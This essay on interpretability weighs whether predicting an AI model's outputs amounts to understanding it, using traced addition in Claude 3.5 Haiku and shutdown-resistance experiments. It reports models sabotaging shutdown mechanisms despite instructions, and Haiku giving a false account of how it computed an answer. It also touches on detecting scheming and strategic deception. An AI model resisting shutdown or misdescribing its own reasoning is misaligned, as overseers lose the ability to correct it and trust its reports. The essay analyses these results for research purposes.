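# Is Predicting an AI Model's Outputs the Same as Understanding Why It Acts?

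## What it means to predict a model and what it means to understand one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs. Developers do not write a modern model's behaviour by hand, so they cannot find the reason for an answer by reading the code. Researchers disagree about when an explanation has succeeded. Some say it succeeds if it lets someone predict the model's outputs, a view known as the predictive criterion. Others say it must identify the causes inside the model, cover many behaviours with a few principles, or fit a particular question and use. Each of these is a success criterion, a condition an explanation must meet before anyone can claim to understand the target model (the model whose behaviour needs explaining).

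An explanation can meet some of these criteria and fail others, as a two-digit sum shows. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it described the method children learn at school: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and then added the tens to make 95. This account predicts the model's answers well, because anyone who carries the one will get 95 and will match the model on every other sum it gets right. But the evidence the researchers gathered by tracing the computation indicates that the account is false as a description of what happened inside the model.

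### Networks, training and the traced sum

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. A typical unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. The network's input numbers represent text, and its output numbers are scores for each possible next piece of text. The numbers it computes in between are called activations. The model computes new activations for every input, but its weights stay fixed while it answers.

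Developers train a network by running it on an enormous number of examples while an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to bring the outputs closer to the wanted ones. Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* that the makers of an ordinary rule-based program determine what it will output, whereas the makers of a learning system specify only how it learns. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in the post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that models learn their own strategies for solving problems, and that these are inscrutable to the people who built them. Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists can know every weight and still fail to follow the network, because so many units interact.

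Training examples come from a distribution, which is the range of possible inputs and how often each kind occurs. An input that differs in kind from those in training or testing is out of distribution, and good performance on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee good performance on it.

Researchers can read any of a model's activations, but a single unit tends to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second, more readable network to replace parts of the model and approximately reproduce its activations. This network has 30 million units, which they call features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The team then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

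For 36+59, the researchers found parallel paths. One path tracked the approximate size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed a feature for a sum near 92. Another path tracked only last digits, running from a feature for a number ending in 9, through one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, to one for a sum ending in 5. The paths then combined to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. No step carried a 1 from the ones column to the tens. The researchers also traced the longer exchange in which they asked the model to explain itself, and found the same kinds of features.

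They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums through a separate process that shaped its weights directly, so its explanations may not match how it does them.

Tracing is also limited because the readable network captures the original model incompletely. The team therefore treats a traced path as a hypothesis and tests it by altering the original model. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The evidence against the carrying story is good, but it rests on a simplified picture of the model.

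### Rival definitions of interpretability

Whether someone who believes the carrying story understands how Haiku adds depends on the definition of understanding, and the field has not agreed on one. The word "prediction" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means the model's own output, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes, but in the dispute over understanding it means a forecast of that output by a person or another model.

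An often-repeated predictive definition of interpretability comes from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016). The paper aimed to help people form better mental models of complex data by showing them typical examples alongside unusual ones that the typical examples fail to represent. It calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives a looser definition that doesn't require efficiency, the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's result".

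*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) makes the plainest argument for this view. It starts with the linear classifier, a program that adds up weighted inputs and sorts cases by the total. People call such a program interpretable because they can picture how it works and use that picture to predict its output for any input. The paper generalises this to argue that we understand the rules a model uses if we can correctly predict its output from the rules we have inferred. Simulatability is based on the same idea. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) defines it as a person's ability to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, and researchers have since measured it in experiments.

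The rules a model uses can differ from the rules an observer has inferred and still give the same outputs. For example, someone who wrongly believes that Haiku adds by carrying the one can predict its answer wherever it adds correctly, so by the predictive criterion that person understands Haiku's addition in those cases. A defender of the criterion could accept this, since for a person who only wants to know what the model will answer, the carrying explanation is as good as the true one and much easier to use.

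Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, objects that the definition doesn't specify which tools the user may have. A user allowed any tool can run an identical copy of the network, which makes every network perfectly interpretable. If no tools are allowed, most of modern science fails the test, since nobody can work out its predictions unaided. Scorzato grants that the definition works in image recognition, where it began, because everyone there assumes the tool is the human eye. It works less well for arithmetic. A second copy of Haiku, run under the same settings, would predict the first one's answers, including its mistakes, but its owner would not learn from this whether either copy carries digits when it adds.

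Other researchers define interpretability by causes. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". The schoolbook account mostly fails by this definition, because the model did not get 95 by carrying. But the definition allows for degrees, and the account is partly right. The model does appear to have memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, and to use the entry for 6 and 9. Miller also separates explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how it was made. Haiku's reply is a sound justification of 95, but the researchers had asked how the model reached it.

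Scorzato thinks that requiring an observer to grasp the whole mechanism, step by step, is too strict and that most good science would fail the test. A physicist understands a simulation through the few equations that determine it, although no one follows the millions of operations the computer performs. This works because the physicist knows that the remaining details, such as which random numbers the program drew, make no difference. With a neural network, it is much harder to know which details can be left out. Describing Haiku's addition as one path for the rough size of the answer and another for the last digit leaves out a great deal, and the description identifies the cause only if the omitted parts do not change the answer.

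Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms that networks have learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to "successfully predict its behavior (even on arbitrary inputs)" or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. The carrying story doesn't meet this definition, however well it predicts, because it doesn't describe the network's mechanism. The parallel-path account does describe the mechanism, but it would count as understanding only if it also helped someone predict the network's behavior or achieve another practical goal. Prediction isn't required, so someone who could use knowledge of the mechanisms to steer the network reliably would meet the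 definition even if they couldn't predict what it would do.

Sharkey and colleagues insist on mechanisms because models and people often solve the same problem in different ways. They cite a small network that learned to do modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) with a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, and a person guessing from the outputs would have assumed a far more ordinary method.

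Prediction is still relevant to understanding. Beisbart and Räz report that some philosophers, including Henk de Regt, think understanding why something happens is more than knowing an explanation of it. They think it also includes abilities, such as seeing roughly what a theory implies without working through the full derivation. On that view, someone who could recite the parallel-path account but had no idea what Haiku would do with a new sum would know an explanation but not understand why Haiku acts as it does.

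### Familiar inputs, any input, altered internals

Some of the disagreement comes from a running together of separate achievements under the one word "predict".

The easiest kind of prediction is for familiar inputs, drawn from the same distribution as the cases already seen. Success at this is weak evidence about the model's process, because rival explanations can agree on all of those cases. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives an example from machine translation, in which a model's behaviour can be read as handling gender directly or as using a person's profession as a proxy. Both readings hold up when researchers repeat the analysis. They differ only in what they predict for inputs out of distribution, and an engineer who wants to fix the model needs to know which is right.

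Predicting outputs on any input is much harder, and it requires predicting the model's mistakes too. Suppose that Haiku's rough-size path estimated 36+59 as 89 instead of about 92. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, so the answer would be ten too low. An estimate of 101 would give 105, which is ten too high. A person who forgets to carry only makes errors that are too low. The two accounts of Haiku's addition therefore imply different patterns of error, and an observer with enough wrong answers might be able to tell them apart.

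If a model makes no errors, we can't use its errors to work out which method it uses. If a model correctly added every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, then carrying, parallel paths and a memorised list of all 10,000 answers would each fit its outputs perfectly. Scorzato makes the more general point that infinitely many models fit the data, however much we collect.

Predicting what the model will do after an intervention, a deliberate change to its internals, is a different kind of task. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on text that does not look like arithmetic, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in which the model had to supply the year. The model used its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, apparently because 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers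 ending in 9, the model's answer became 1998, as the last-digit path implies.

The swap is good evidence that the feature does the job the researchers attribute to it. It does not rule out carrying, because 6+9 and 9+9 both carry a 1. A sharper test would use a pair that carries nothing, such as replacing the feature for 6 and 9 in 36+59 with one for 1 and 2. If the model carries, the answer should be 83, with a 3 in the ones column and 3+5 in the tens, whereas if it uses parallel paths, the answer should be 93, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 3. Both explanations could still predict the same answers on all ordinary sums.

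Miller sorts explanatory questions along similar lines, following Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "Ladder of Causation". Answering a what-question requires only knowing which events occur together. Answering a how-question requires reasoning about what would happen if something were changed, and answering a why-question requires reasoning about alternative causes that did not occur.

The ladder metaphor is misleading in one respect, because a person can make a harder-looking kind of prediction without being able to make the others. Someone with a copy of a network can predict its outputs on any input without knowing what any of its activations do. Lindsey and colleagues are in nearly the reverse position. They can predict the effect of a swap on a prompt they have traced, but their tracing gave them no satisfying account of about three in four prompts.

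### Three accounts of explanation

Three accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science lie behind the alternatives to the predictive criterion. On the causal-mechanical account, to explain something is to show the causes, parts and interactions that produce it. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies a version of this account to neural networks, with neurons, circuits and patterns of activation as the parts. On the unificationist account, to explain is to derive many facts from few patterns of reasoning, so the fact that one feature helps to account for both a plain sum and the year in a citation counts in favour of the last-digit path. On the pragmatic account, what counts as an explanation depends on the question, who is asking and how they will use the answer, so a pupil checking the sum and an engineer looking for the source of wrong answers may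 need different explanations of the same 95.

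## Deciding which question the explanation must answer, and for what use

The pupil and the engineer ask different questions about the same 95, so anyone judging a claim to understand a model has to find out which question the explanation answers before testing how well it answers it. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed a way to identify the question. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and argues that the wording of a why-question usually leaves part of the question unstated.

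### The parts of a why-question

On this theory, a why-question Q is a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩. The topic, P, is the fact that puzzles the asker. The contrast class, X, is the set of possibilities containing the topic and whatever might have been the case instead. The relevance relation, R, specifies the kind of reason the asker wants, such as a cause, a motive or a purpose.

The right answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on the alternative the asker has in mind. If the asker means "rather than the pear", a good answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If the asker means "rather than refuse it", that answer doesn't help, because the asker wants Adam's motive. The relevance relation, or the kind of explanation wanted, can also change while the topic stays the same. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want the mechanism, which is that the heart pumps it, or the function, which is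 to bring oxygen to the tissues.

A direct answer to a why-question has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer asserts that P and A are true and that every other member of X is false. A must also stand in the relation R to P and the alternatives. A why-question therefore arises only if accepted background knowledge implies that P is true and the alternatives are false, and does not rule out every relevant answer. For example, "Why does this model want to survive?" does not arise until there is good reason to think that the model wants to survive.

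Van Fraassen grades an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic (the fact to be explained) over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. When we judge the second, we have to set aside our knowledge that the topic is true. Otherwise the topic would already have probability 1, and no answer could raise it.

A university admissions example illustrates the comparison with other answers. A university admitted women at a lower rate than men, so being a woman seemed to explain why Janet was rejected. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. Once we know that Janet applied in history, knowing her sex doesn't change our estimate of her chances. The department "screens off" her sex, which means that Prob(rejected | history and woman) = Prob(rejected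 | history). Van Fraassen offers no formula for combining the three grades, and says he is less confident in them than in his account of questions.

### Why did the model resist shutdown?

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave several models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Palisade reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test.

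"Why did the model resist?" can mean several things, which call for different answers. If the question is why o3 resisted when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not, the answer has to name a difference between the two models, such as their training. An instruction that both received cannot be the whole answer. If the question is why o3 disabled the script rather than letting it run, the wording of the instructions may well be the answer, provided other wording would have led o3 to comply. The answer also depends on the relevance relation. An engineer repairing the prompt wants to know what triggered the behaviour, while someone worried about disobedient AI wants to know what aim the behaviour served.

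Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) compared two explanations. One was that the models were pursuing their own goal of staying in existence. The other was that they had conflicting instructions, to finish the maths and to accept shutdown, and hadn't been told clearly which took priority.

The investigators built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it. They told the model to keep running a command that delivered maths problems until it received the message "Done", and then to submit its answers. The third call returned a problem and a notice that the next call would shut the machine down, so a model that kept following the instruction could not submit its answers. They counted a run as compliant only if Gemini made the next call immediately.

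Gemini writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. The team read what it wrote just after the shutdown notice. Whenever Gemini had been warned of a shutdown and still failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. This suggested that the conflict between instructions caused the failures, so the team tested the idea by changing the prompt and the timing of the shutdown, running each version 1,000 times.

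| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Timing of the shutdown | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no mention of shutdown) | Before it could submit answers | 7% |
| The same, plus a warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | Before it could submit answers | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | Before it could submit answers | 100% |
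| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | Before it could submit answers | 100% |
| The original instructions | After it had submitted answers | 100% |

The last two rows best separate the rival answers. A strong drive to survive should have appeared when the model faced deletion, and it should not have disappeared once the maths was finished. In 500-run tests, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied every time when given the same clear instructions, with or without the threat of deletion, and when the shutdown was moved to the end.

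Google DeepMind's team also counted Gemini as non-compliant if it tried to submit its answers early, save them or look at a file, so the 7% figure does not mean that Gemini fought the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, which helps explain why Gemini complied in all of Palisade's tests with an explicit instruction but in only 84% of Google DeepMind's. The question of why the model resisted therefore applies to more runs under Google DeepMind's definition than under Palisade's.

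The rise from 84% to 100% may also be partly due to a second change in the prompt. Besides stating which instruction took priority, the new prompt told Gemini to keep calling for the next problem. The team added this because they had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

In van Fraassen's terms, the clear instructions screen off the threat of deletion, since compliance is 100% with or without it. But a firm instruction could outweigh a weak preference for self-preservation in every run. Adding the threat to the milder warning, where Gemini's behavior already varied between runs, would have been a more sensitive test. Google DeepMind accepts that the results are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation and says only that this environment is too noisy to measure one.

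Gemini may also have treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle. Another copy of Gemini classified the chains of thought, and people checked a sample of its verdicts. By its count, Gemini considered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of non-compliant runs under the original instructions and in 89% of those under the warning, though there were fewer non-compliant runs under the warning. One reader objected that the warning was hardly ambiguous, because a person who is told to let someone take their pen during a quiz doesn't hide the pen. An investigator replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because players there assume that an announcement threatening to end the game is something to get around. This explanation is plausible, but it differs from the explanation that Gemini didn't know which instruction took priority.

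Later results limit how far the answer extends. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's tests of thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance but raised it from 93% to 97% in xAI's Grok 4. In one prompt, Palisade told models that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Palisade considered survival behaviour and unclear instructions as causes, but concluded that these "can't be the whole explanation".

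Google DeepMind tried Palisade's earlier clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own prompts. It took this as more evidence that models are sensitive to wording, which may be right. Unclear instructions are a good explanation of why Gemini, o3 and o4-mini resisted under the old wording and complied under the new, but they don't explain why Grok 4 resists when the instruction is clear.

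Readers of the study also disagreed about which question was worth asking. One was interested in instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. On that view, Gemini's reasoning that it had to keep running to finish the maths is an early example of the danger, and a prompt that forbids this one example will not stop the others. An investigator replied that a model that adopts a goal from its prompt differs importantly from one that carries its own goal from one situation to the next. Developers can restrain the first kind by ranking its instructions. Both sides roughly agreed on what Gemini had done, but disagreed about what it implied for other tasks and later models.

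The investigators answered their question by reading the model's chain of thought and changing the prompt and the timing, without examining any activations. The chain of thought alone would have been weak evidence, since Haiku's description of how it added numbers was wrong. But the interventions on the input altered the behaviour in the direction the explanation implied.

### Seeing what follows without calculating it

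A correct answer can still be useless to the person who receives it. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks address this problem in their 2005 paper *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, where they call a theory intelligible to its users if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see, without solving an equation, that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure. Intelligibility in this sense depends on the users' skills as well as on the theory.

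The explanation that shutdown resistance comes from conflicting instructions meets this criterion well. Someone who understands it can see that resistance should fade once the model has submitted its answers, although nobody could derive the 84% figure from it. Running a copy of Gemini would produce that figure without showing why resistance should fade.

Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that AI researchers should start by deciding what understanding they want to produce and who needs it. A doctor or parole officer who uses a model will never have a computer scientist's expertise, yet researchers often build explanations that suit themselves.

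Philosophers have traditionally required an explanation to be true. Páez thinks explanations of opaque models such as deep networks cannot meet this requirement, because nobody can trace a decision back through the network's layers. That claim was easier to defend in 2019, before Lindsey and colleagues traced some answers, though far from all. He proposes explaining the model with a simpler stand-in, which works like a subway map. The map distorts the distances between stations but is useful as long as it has the right lines, stations and intersections. A good stand-in has to match the original closely enough, come with a clear account of where it fails, and make sense to its intended user.

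Páez does not accept every useful explanation as adequate. He distinguishes functional understanding, which concerns a thing's purpose and how its outputs relate to its inputs, from mechanistic understanding, which concerns its parts and processes. For example, an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it for seven (functional) and because a circuit has closed (mechanistic). People who know only which inputs go with which outputs cannot tell whether the pattern will hold when the data change, or who is responsible when a model makes an unexpected and harmful decision. Páez adds that a user who tinkers with a model's inputs gets generalisations with "a very weak inductive base".

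This criticism partly applies to the shutdown study, whose investigators say resistance could well return in a modified version of their environment. But they did more than tinker, because they had a hypothesis about why Gemini resisted, and it implied that moving the shutdown to the end would remove the resistance.

### Whether anything can explain anything

Páez stresses context but rejects van Fraassen's theory because he thinks it leaves explanation without any objectivity. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made the best-known case for that complaint in their 1987 paper *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (reprinted as Salmon and Kitcher 1997), objecting that the theory places no restriction on the relevance relation.

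*The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) sets out Kitcher's formal version of the argument. For any two true statements A and B, we can define a contrast class that contains only B and not-B, and a relevance relation that links only A to the topic B and that contrast class. A is then the only direct answer to the question "why B?" For example, this construction makes "Paris is the capital of France" the only direct answer to "why did Gemini resist shutdown?"

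Kitcher and Salmon ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day of that year, and they take the influence of the stars as the relevance relation. On van Fraassen's theory, an accurate list of planetary positions would then count as an explanation. To exclude it, they argue, he needs an objective standard of relevance, and then his theory is no longer purely pragmatic.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen had already supplied a restriction. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context selects among the scientifically relevant factors. On this view, the question about Kennedy should be rejected rather than answered, because current science does not accept astrology. Cani defends van Fraassen in the same way, and accepts the consequence that the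 stars could explain a death in a community whose accepted science included astrology.

The reply rules out the absurd cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that it relies heavily on existing science. The reply gives little guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something. A defender can answer that no theory of explanation does better.

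This weakness matters more for AI than for medicine. Lloyd and Anderson can use an established biomedical theory to say that smoking is relevant to lung cancer. Researchers have no comparably settled theory of language models they can use to judge whether a drive to survive, a sentence in a chain of thought or a pattern of activations is the right kind of reason for a model's behaviour. Anyone who offers one of these as an explanation has to defend the choice with experiments.

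A reader can use van Fraassen's account of questions without accepting the rest of his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional theories of explanation can accept that people's interests determine which question they ask. The disputed claim is that, once the question is fully specified, interests also determine whether an answer explains the topic.

Van Fraassen argues for the stronger claim with a story about a tower. A tower's height normally explains the length of its shadow, but this tower's owner built it that high so that its shadow would reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. The shadow therefore seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon reply that the owner's desire for a long shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. Their reply is convincing, and it also applies to AI. Our interests determine whether we ask about Gemini's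 prompt or about how Gemini differs from Grok 4, but not whether rewording the prompt changes what Gemini does.

### Useful results or full understanding

"Pragmatic" can also simply mean useful, and a dispute in December 2025 concerned that sense. It began when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Neel Nanda and his colleagues' team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests that researchers can run on today's models to track progress towards a more distant goal, which they call a North Star. In the shutdown study, the North Star was to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is, and a suitable proxy task was to find a change of prompt that would stop the behaviour. Another example is suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

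The team changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as features people can more easily read. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress largely by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given amount of remaining error meant in practice. The team learned more when it tried to use the features. It had predicted that classifiers built from them would generalize better to data unlike their training data, but this was mostly false.

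A proxy task can test understanding, not just usefulness. Google DeepMind says that for a project meant to explain something, the task can be to derive a prediction from the explanation and test it, such as how a model will behave after researchers remove a particular direction from its activations. This is close to de Regt and Dieks's criterion but adds an experiment.

The team's advice on methods is "Just do what works". It starts with the tools that take the least effort, including prompts and the chain of thought, and it no longer believes that examining a model's internals is inherently more rigorous. Like an engineer, it accepts any tool that helps to describe or predict a model. This attitude resembles van Fraassen's view of science, in which an acceptable theory must be right about what people can observe but need not be true about what they cannot. But whether a tool is good enough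 depends on the question, as it did with the explanation that Haiku carries the one.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that outward behaviour is often not enough to settle the most important questions, such as whether a model is scheming. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives little information per run and can mislead. Looking inside the model, he says, is like using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once.

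Gao also argues that the more researchers understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working on models unlike today's, "or at least warn you before it fails". Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until the fault disappears doesn't know when it will come back.

Later tests of shutdown resistance somewhat support Gao's point. Google DeepMind's wording stopped the resistance in three models, but in Palisade's follow-up some versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, still resisted occasionally. Google DeepMind speculated that models specialised for coding are biased towards anything that looks like a coding puzzle. The team understood the cause well enough to find a fix but couldn't say which models it would fail on. But nobody has shown that an explanation of Gemini's internals would have predicted the behaviour of Codex or Grok 4.

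The pragmatists acknowledge that proxy tasks are also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for the measure. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could get a perfect score on a test and still miss real strategic deception. A proxy can also go out of date. Researchers can extract secrets from some models by writing the first words of the reply, such as "My secret plan is", and having the model continue. One commenter expects this to work less well as models get better at noticing the trick, so success today might be weak evidence about the models that matter.

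Nanda's team replies that researchers should keep asking how the proxy and the goal could differ, test the method on a different distribution, and change the task when it no longer measures progress toward the goal. This advice is sensible where researchers have an independent way to find out the truth. It is harder to follow for deception, because researchers can discover that the lie detector misses strategic lies only if they already have examples they know to be strategic lies. Google DeepMind partly concedes this and says it would be reasonable to put off studying lie detection until better natural examples are available.

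The ambitious programme has a different problem, which is that full understanding may be unattainable, as Gao admits. He also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. A commenter on his essay argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the parts relevant to one question doesn't solve this, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. The commenter also asked what makes the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. Some researchers are trying a middle way by training another model to do the interpreting.

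## Why a correct prediction can fail to explain

Nanda's team tests an explanation by deriving a prediction from it. Many philosophers of science in the mid-twentieth century saw a much closer connection, holding that an explanation and a prediction are the same argument, made after the event in one case and before it in the other. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets out this view in detail. If this view is right, the predictive criterion has a good philosophical basis.

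### Explanation as derivation

Hempel and Oppenheim begin with a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury, so the level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does, and the level rises. This account combines particular conditions (a glass tube partly filled with mercury is in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and laws logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

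On this model, every explanation of an event has the same structure. Conditions C₁, …, Cₖ and laws L₁, …, Lᵣ make up the explanans, the statements that do the explaining. From them we deduce the explanandum, E, a statement that describes the event. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements:

1. E must follow logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans must contain general laws, and the deduction must need them.
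3. It must be possible to test the explanans by experiment or observation.
4. The explanans must be true.

If a correct explanation needed only strong evidence and didn't have to be true, an account could be correct for years and stop being correct when contrary evidence appeared. We would normally say that it had never been correct.

Hempel and Oppenheim apply the same four requirements to scientific prediction. We explain E if we find the conditions and laws after learning that it happened, and predict E if we derive it from them beforehand. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless it "could have served as a basis for predicting" the event. By this standard, a burst tyre does not fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), Hempel still held that deductive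 explanation and prediction have the same structure.

### Where prediction and explanation come apart

The best-known objection concerns a flagpole. We can deduce the length of its shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains the length. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Both deductions meet all four requirements, so the requirements leave out the direction of explanation. Similarly, we can deduce that the second number in Haiku's sum was 59 from the answer, 95, and the first number, 36, but the answer doesn't explain why the user typed 59.

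Two things with a common cause can predict each other perfectly even if neither explains the other. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading lets a sailor predict a storm, but the reading does not cause the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, and pushing the needle down by hand would not bring bad weather. A model's chain of thought might be related to its answer in the same way. If the same earlier activations produce both, the written reasoning will be a good guide to the answer even if the reasoning did not help produce that answer.

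An example from Wesley Salmon, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that a correct prediction can rest on an irrelevant fact. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he will not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not the reason he won't become pregnant. Salmon remarks that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Similarly, if a model refuses every request for help with building a bomb, it also refuses every such request written in French. The rule that it refuses bomb-building requests in French would correctly predict the next such refusal but wrongly suggest that the language mattered.

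Salmon concluded that an explanation must cite causes. Others, including Kitcher, still held that explaining a fact means deriving it, but looked for a further condition to exclude derivations that don't explain. On both views, being able to derive a fact in advance is not enough to explain it.

The philosopher Michael Scriven disputed the other half of the thesis, that every good explanation could have served as a prediction. Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in a minority of them. A doctor can explain why a patient has paresis by pointing to his untreated syphilis. But before the paresis developed, the doctor should have predicted that the patient would not get it. A follower of Hempel can reply, as with the burst tyre, that the explanation is incomplete until we know what distinguishes the patients who develop the disease.

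In the shutdown experiments, Gemini still failed to comply in 16% of runs when Google DeepMind told it to allow a shutdown. Its conflicting instructions help explain those failures, but the best prediction for any single run was that it would comply. Salmon's statistical model of explanation allows for such cases. It requires an explanation to cite every factor that changes the probability of the outcome and to give the probabilities correctly, but the outcome can be unlikely.

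The software that runs a language model usually picks each next piece of text by a random draw weighted by the model's scores. When an unlikely word comes up, there may be no reason for it beyond the scores and the draw. Failing to predict one run is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, much weaker than failing to predict how often something happens over a thousand runs.

### Lookup tables and exact copies

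A lookup table is a list that gives the output for each input. Someone with a table of Haiku's answers to every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 could predict every answer. But the table wouldn't explain why Haiku answers 95 to 36+59, because the entry for that sum just repeats the answer.

Hempel's model can exclude the table because the model requires an explanation to include a law. He distinguished laws from statements that merely happen to be true of every case. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true, but it does not explain why any member is bald, whereas the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure does explain why a particular gas expanded. A list of results resembles the statement about the school board. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel never found a satisfactory way to define the difference between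 laws and such statements. The predictive criterion doesn't require a law, so by that criterion the table's owner understands Haiku's addition.

Scorzato's imagined exact copy of the target model is a harder case for Hempel. Two networks with the same weights and settings give the same output for the same input, and this counts as a general law. If the copy answers 95, we can deduce that the original will too, and the deduction meets all four requirements. But the copy's answer doesn't explain the original's, just as the barometer doesn't explain the storm. The two answers agree because both come from the same weights and the same input.

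Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, discusses an oracle imagined by de Regt and Dieks that predicts every observation correctly without showing how. De Regt and Dieks denied that it would be a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions arise. Chirimuuta adds that a model that simply reproduced the brain would be no easier to understand than the brain itself. A copied network is convenient for experiments, but it is also no easier to understand than the original.

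### Two ways to add on a clock

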